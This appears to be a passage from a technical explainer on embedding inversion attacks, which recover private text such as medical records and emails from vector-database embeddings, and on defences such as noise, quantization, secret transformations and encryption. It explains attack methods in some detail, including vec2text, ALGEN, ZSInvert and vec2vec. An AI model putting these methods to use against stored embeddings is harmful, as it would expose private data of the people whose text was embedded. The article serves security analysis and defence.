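Comparisons within the study are more useful. Text-embedding-3-small had the highest rate for every kind of text and GTR-base the lowest, so the results give no sign that newer commercial encoders are harder to invert. The ranking could change, because Elaasar and Lopes trained each model only once. The base inverter they selected for OpenAI's encoder had also trained for four times as many steps as the one for GTR-base, which may explain part of the gap.

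The 47.4% is for health-related prompts, which contain words such as "symptom" or "hospital" and have little in common with patient records. Many probably follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of", which a language model can complete with little help from the embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how well their models would do without the embedding. When they had a language model reword the general prompts, exact match fell for all three encoders. This fits the idea that familiar phrasing makes the attack easier, though the rewording may have changed other things as well.

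Many of the failed reconstructions were close in meaning to the original text. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts, was above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose, though it doesn't measure whether names or numbers are right. In one reconstruction, a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults became a question about its symptoms and treatment, so an eavesdropper would learn the topic but not what the person had asked.

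Code had the lowest recovery rates, but the snippets were only one or two lines long, and the attack had been trained on web passages. The result therefore offers little reassurance to users of editors such as Cursor. Nobody has shown how much better the attack would do after training on code.

### Passages of several hundred tokens

Most of these tests use texts far shorter than those in a typical vector database. Morris and colleagues tested texts of at most 128 tokens. According to *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026), a study of attacks on retrieval systems, Microsoft's Azure AI Search recommends chunks of 512 tokens, Google's Agent Search limits them to 500 by default, and both Google's RAG Engine and the LlamaIndex toolkit default to 1,024.

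No test published by early December 2026 appears to report how often vec2text recovers passages of this size exactly. The closest is in *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which compares vec2text with its own system on clinical trial abstracts averaging 304 tokens. It measures the cosine similarity between the original and reconstructed abstracts. The published GTR-base model reached 0.70, rising to 0.77 after further training on about 190,000 abstracts with the limit raised to 512 tokens. These values are not comparable with the 0.99 in the earlier tests, because a different encoder produced them.

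Similarity rose to 0.82 when Ondov and colleagues embedded and inverted each section of an abstract separately, which an attacker who has only one embedding for the whole abstract can't do. The text was still poor. Two medically trained members of the team compared 50 of these reconstructions with real abstracts and mistook only one for real. One reconstruction changed a mean age of 15.5 years to 22.5, and others contained invented phrases such as "resected apnea". The team acknowledges that a larger model than T5-base might make iterative correction work better on such texts.

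*Rep2Text* (2025) also recovered longer texts less accurately, though it worked from a language model's internal representation of the last token, which is not the kind of embedding that vector databases store. Its score for single-word overlap fell from 0.46 at 16 tokens to 0.30 at 128, and stayed there at 256. Scores for names and sentence structure kept falling, but the reconstructions mostly preserved the topic.

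The 81-token ada-002 result implies about 97% accuracy per token under the simple model used earlier. At 512 tokens, that would give an exact match less than once in a million attempts. But exact match is a poor measure of harm at this length, because someone who read a 512-token contract with one word in ten wrong would still learn most of its contents. No published test shows whether vec2text can recover text of that length that accurately.

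## Later attacks and the defences against them

Vec2text needs two networks trained for the encoder under attack, millions of texts with their embeddings, and access to the encoder while the attack runs. Later attacks drop one or more of these requirements but recover less of the exact wording.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025) cut the number of text-embedding pairs an attacker needs to 1,000 or fewer in *ALGEN*. By their account, an earlier attack by Huang and colleagues (2024), which trains a stand-in for the victim's encoder, needed about 8,000. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025) introduced ZSInvert in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*. It needs no training for a particular encoder. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe vec2vec in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. It needs neither text-embedding pairs nor access to the victim's encoder.

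| Attack | Training for each encoder | Text-embedding pairs | Access to the victim's encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2text | Two large networks | Millions | Up to 3,200 queries per text |
| Huang and colleagues | A stand-in encoder | About 8,000 | None beyond the pairs |
| ALGEN | One matrix | 1 to 1,000 | None beyond the pairs |
| ZSInvert | None | None | Throughout the attack |
| Vec2vec | A translator | None, but many stolen embeddings | None |

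ALGEN's attacker first trains a generator on 150,000 public texts to turn the embeddings of the attacker's own encoder into text. A single matrix W then converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's. To find W, the attacker embeds the leaked texts with their own encoder and minimises the squared error:

Σ ‖e_attacker − e_victim W‖², summed over the leaked pairs

This is ordinary linear regression, so it takes one calculation and no training. With 1,000 pairs, Chen and colleagues reached a Rouge-L of about 41 on both ada-002 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Rouge-L runs from 0 to 100 and measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. Vec2text, trained on the same few pairs for other encoders, never scored above 18.

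With a single leaked pair, ALGEN scored about 10, only slightly above the 7 that random embeddings scored. Its generator scored only 54 even on the attacker's own embeddings, so a better generator might recover more.

### Guessing with a general language model

ZSInvert builds up a text word by word. A general language model generates likely continuations, which keeps the text fluent. The attacker then embeds each candidate and selects the ones closest to the target embedding. The language model does not need to be trained for a particular encoder, so an attacker can target a new one without any preparation.

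Zhang and colleagues report token F1 scores of 50 to 60 for ZSInvert. Vec2text's base inverter reached 67 on short Wikipedia passages before any corrections, and the word-set attack from 2020 reached 51, although on different texts. ZSInvert's advantage is that it produces readable sentences for encoders that nobody has trained an inverter for.

GPT-4, used as a judge, classified 82 to 92% of reconstructed Enron emails as leaking information. The criterion was whether any information had leaked, so a reconstruction with the right topic but every name wrong could count as a leak. These figures are therefore not comparable with exact-match rates.

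Zero2Text (2026) also needs no advance training. It fits a regression between embeddings during the attack, using the embeddings of its own guesses.

Related methods recover text from other outputs of language models. In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris and colleagues recovered 27% of hidden prompts exactly from the probabilities that Meta's Llama 2 gave to each possible next word. A service that publishes those probabilities can therefore expose a prompt even if it stores no embeddings.

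### Translating between encoders

Keeping the encoder private defeats vec2text and ZSInvert, because both require the attacker to embed guesses with it. But an attacker who has many embeddings from an unknown encoder can use vec2vec to translate them into the embeddings of a known one, then invert those.

The method relies on the idea that encoders trained for the same purpose arrange texts in much the same pattern, even though the individual numbers differ. If "invoice" and "unpaid bill" are close together in one encoder's embeddings, they should be close in another's. Matching the two patterns could then show how to translate one encoder's embeddings into the other's, without any text embedded by both.

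Vec2vec has an input network for each encoder (A₁ and A₂), a shared network T, and an output network for each encoder (B₁ and B₂). To translate from the first encoder to the second, it computes:

F₁(e) = B₂(T(A₁(e)))

Four training pressures push this towards a correct translation:

- Other networks try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to fool them.
- An embedding sent through the shared network and back out to its own encoder should come back unchanged.
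- An embedding translated to the other encoder and back should also come back unchanged.
- Two embeddings that are similar before translation should be about as similar afterwards.

A translator trained only on the first objective could satisfy it by producing realistic embeddings of the wrong texts. In tests on one pair of encoders, removing either of the last two objectives made the translator no better than chance at finding the right text.

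Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two non-overlapping sets of a million Wikipedia passages, one set per encoder. They then translated new embeddings and looked for the closest match to each among 8,192 real ones. The closest match was correct for 82 to 100% of texts, depending on the pair of encoders. Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence that translation works, because encoders built on the same underlying model were nearly compatible without it. For encoders built on different models, searching with untranslated embeddings found almost no correct matches, while searching with vec2vec's translations found the correct match for at least 82% of texts.

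The introduction to the paper by Jha and colleagues gives cosine similarities to the true embeddings of up to 0.96, but its main results go no higher than 0.92. For translations into GTR-base they were 0.74 to 0.82, which is too low for precise inversion, so the paper used a zero-shot method like ZSInvert instead of vec2text. For the best pairs of encoders, a GPT-4o judge found leaked information in 80% of the 50 Enron emails tested and 67% of tweets. In one example, a message to John listing trades became a text about how "future transactions may await John G", which reveals the subject and a first name but not the trades.

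Results on medical records were uneven. Between encoders built on different models, the right record ranked first for 1 to 60% of records. Jha and colleagues also tried to pick each patient's conditions from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. At least one of the ten closest descriptions was correct for 9 to 36% of records, compared with 76% or more using the true embeddings.

The attack also needs many stolen embeddings. With 50,000 embeddings from the unknown encoder, one translator matched 81% of texts, but with 10,000 it matched 1%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. In the main experiments, both encoders had embedded Wikipedia text. A thief would have to match, for example, a law firm's contracts against public text, and the results don't show how well that works.

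Dar (2025) criticises vec2vec as computationally demanding and unstable, but his alternative, *mini-vec2vec*, makes the threat more practical. It groups each encoder's embeddings into clusters, then matches clusters across the two encoders by how similar each is to the other clusters from its own encoder. It uses these pairs to estimate a rotation from one encoder's embeddings to the other's, and refines the rotation over 50 to 100 rounds. Dar reports that this equals or beats vec2vec while running on an ordinary processor and using 60,000 embeddings instead of two million. Like vec2vec, it assumes that both sets of texts come from the same kind of source.

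### Adding noise

The simplest defence adds a small random number to each number in an embedding before storing it:

φ_noisy(x) = φ(x) + λε

Each number in ε comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets the amount of noise. The noise is meant to degrade the reconstruction without degrading search.

The usual measure of search quality here is nDCG@10. It adds up the relevance scores of the first ten results, each divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is the result's rank, and then divides this sum by the sum for a perfect ranking. If a query has one relevant document, placing it first scores 1, placing it third scores 0.5, and leaving it out of the top ten scores 0.

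Morris and colleagues tested noise on GTR-base with texts cut to 32 tokens and ten rounds of correction:

| λ | nDCG@10 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

In the appendix of the 2023 paper, BLEU fell to 13% of its original value at λ = 0.01, while search quality fell by only 2%. At λ = 0.1, search stopped working. The main text instead states that retrieval still works at λ = 0.1 while BLEU drops by 10%, which fits the appendix's results for λ = 0.001.

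The geometry of an embedding explains why the useful range is so narrow. For an embedding of length 1 with 768 numbers, the noise has a length of about λ√768 and is nearly at a right angle to the embedding. The cosine similarity between the noisy and clean versions is therefore about:

1 / √(1 + 768λ²)

This gives 0.9996 at λ = 0.001, 0.96 at 0.01 and 0.34 at 0.1.

A hypothesis with a similarity of 0.99 to the true embedding differs from it by a vector of length 0.14. Noise at λ = 0.01 adds a random vector twice as long, 0.28, which reduces the similarity between the noisy and true embeddings to 0.96. The corrector was trained only on differences between noise-free embeddings, so at this noise level it can no longer identify which small changes of wording would improve the hypothesis.

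ZSInvert kept roughly the same token F1 at this noise level. It only has to rank candidates by similarity, and random noise mostly points in directions that don't affect how two texts rank against each other. If a candidate has a similarity of c to the true text, the true text leads it by 1 − c without noise. Noise typically shifts that lead by about λ√(2 − 2c). For c = 0.85, the lead is 0.15 and the shift is about 0.005, so the true text still ranks well ahead. For c = 0.9999, the shift is larger than the lead, and the ranking is close to random. Noise therefore obscures very small differences, such as a comma, but not the topic.

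By the same calculation, the noisy embedding would nearly always be closer to the original text's embedding than to that of another text with a similarity of 0.99 to the original, so much of the wording may survive too. The low BLEU score at λ = 0.01 shows only that an attack trained on clean embeddings fails, not that the noise has removed the wording.

Zhuang, Koopman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Threat of Vec2Text to Dense Retrieval Systems*, tested whether training on noisy embeddings overcomes the defence. They used an encoder they had trained themselves, following a design called DPR, and set λ to 0.1.

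| Vec2text trained on | BLEU on noisy embeddings | Token F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean embeddings | 12.7 | 45.5 | 0% |
| Noisy embeddings | 21.0 | 55.3 | 0.7% |

Retraining improved recovery, but exact matches remained rare. This is good evidence that noise usually prevents vec2text itself from recovering a text exactly, although with a token F1 of 55 an attacker still recovers many of the words.

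Noise at λ = 0.1 barely harmed search with DPR, though the same level ruins search with GTR-base. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the two encoders measure similarity. DPR's embeddings need not have length 1, and the same noise affects a longer vector less. Anyone using noise as a defence would therefore have to tune it for their own encoder.

### Shorter and coarser embeddings

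Many systems compress embeddings to save space, which also interferes with vec2text. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in GTR-base embeddings to one of about 255 levels, so it takes 8 bits instead of 32. On ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while retrieval quality (nDCG@10) stayed at 0.281. On Quora questions, BLEU fell only from 35.9 to 27.3.

The drop on ArguAna is surprisingly large. In a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, the largest number is typically around 0.12. Rounding would move each number by about 0.0003, which is less than the noise at λ = 0.001, and that noise lowered vec2text's BLEU score by only a tenth. Something else in the set-up may have contributed. Seputis and colleagues warn that an attacker could train on rounded embeddings, but they didn't test this. Until someone does, 8-bit storage is better seen as a way to save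 space than as protection.

Zhuang and colleagues tested product quantization, which cuts an embedding into pieces and replaces each piece with the number of its nearest entry in a codebook. BLEU fell from 79.2 to 2.2 with no loss in search accuracy, and the index shrank from 61 GB to 16 GB. Each piece here was a single number with 256 possible codes, so the codes describe the embedding about as finely as 8-bit rounding does. BLEU may have fallen so far because vec2text received the codes themselves, whose numbering is arbitrary. A thief who also took the codebook, which the search program needs, could convert the codes back into a close copy of the embedding.

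The evidence is stronger for shorter embeddings as a defence. Zhuang and colleagues trained a version of their encoder with 256 numbers instead of 768, then trained a new vec2text model to attack it. Exact match fell from 43.0% to 5.9%, while the share of questions with an answer among the top ten results fell only from 74.8% to 73.1%. Token F1 was still 60, so the attack again recovered many of the words even when it didn't recover the exact text.

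The way an encoder combines its tokens' vectors also affects how much text can be recovered. The attack recovered 57.9% of texts exactly when the encoder averaged all the tokens' vectors, and 50.0% when it used the vector of a single summary token. Search worked equally well with both. None of these choices helps a company that buys its embeddings from a provider and can't change the encoder.

### Secret transformations and encryption

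Zhuang and colleagues also propose giving each customer a secret transformation. In their test, they multiplied every embedding by −2.6. This multiplies every dot product between a query and a document by 6.76, so search results stay the same. Vec2text's BLEU score fell to 1.1.

That test was too easy for the defence to pass. An attacker who knows the encoder could compare the average length of the stolen embeddings with the usual length, find the factor of 2.6, and try both signs. A secret rotation would be harder to undo and would still preserve every similarity, but a modest leak could expose it. If each embedding has 768 numbers, 768 suitable pairs of original and transformed embeddings are enough to work out any linear transformation exactly. ALGEN's regression does a similar calculation. Chen and colleagues tried their attack on embeddings protected by noise, by differential privacy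 (noise calibrated to limit what any one item reveals) and by a watermark based on a linear transformation, and none of these defences was effective. Mini-vec2vec is designed to find a rotation without any pairs, using only the pattern of the embeddings.

Proper encryption removes the pattern that the attack relies on. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a test in which vec2text received encrypted embeddings, converted into a list of numbers of the length it expects. Without the key, the encrypted data look like random numbers, so vec2text cannot use them to recover the text. The researchers also gave such data to a small Llama model, which wrote grammatical text unrelated to the original. It did the same with random numbers, so fluent output does not prove that an attack has worked.

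Ordinary encryption makes embeddings look random, so they can't be searched by similarity until they are decrypted. If a service encrypts embeddings only on disk, it has to decrypt them to search, so the encryption protects against a stolen drive but not against the service itself or an intruder on the running system. If the customer keeps the key, the customer's machines have to do the search. Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate similarities without decrypting the embeddings, but each calculation takes far more time and memory than usual, which is a serious drawback when every query may involve millions of embeddings.

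### Limiting access

Chen and colleagues describe three ways for an attacker to get embeddings: abusing a service that returns them, intercepting traffic between an AI agent and its database, and finding a database that an insider has misconfigured. Ordinary security measures apply to all three. A search service can return document numbers instead of embeddings, encrypt its connections, and limit each user to the documents they are allowed to read.

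Restricting access to the encoder helps less. A provider could limit queries, but an attacker can run an open encoder on their own hardware, and ALGEN needs no queries once it has its pairs of texts and embeddings. A small database with a private encoder is safer, since vec2vec did badly with 10,000 embeddings.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, includes "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses" in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry names embedding inversion as a way to recover source data and recommends fine-grained access controls.

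European data protection law has no special rule for embeddings. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, information counts as anonymous only if nobody can identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used, considering the cost, time and technology required. Since vec2text can cheaply recover most full names from embeddings of short clinical notes, such an embedding would be hard to call anonymous if whoever holds it can also query the encoder.
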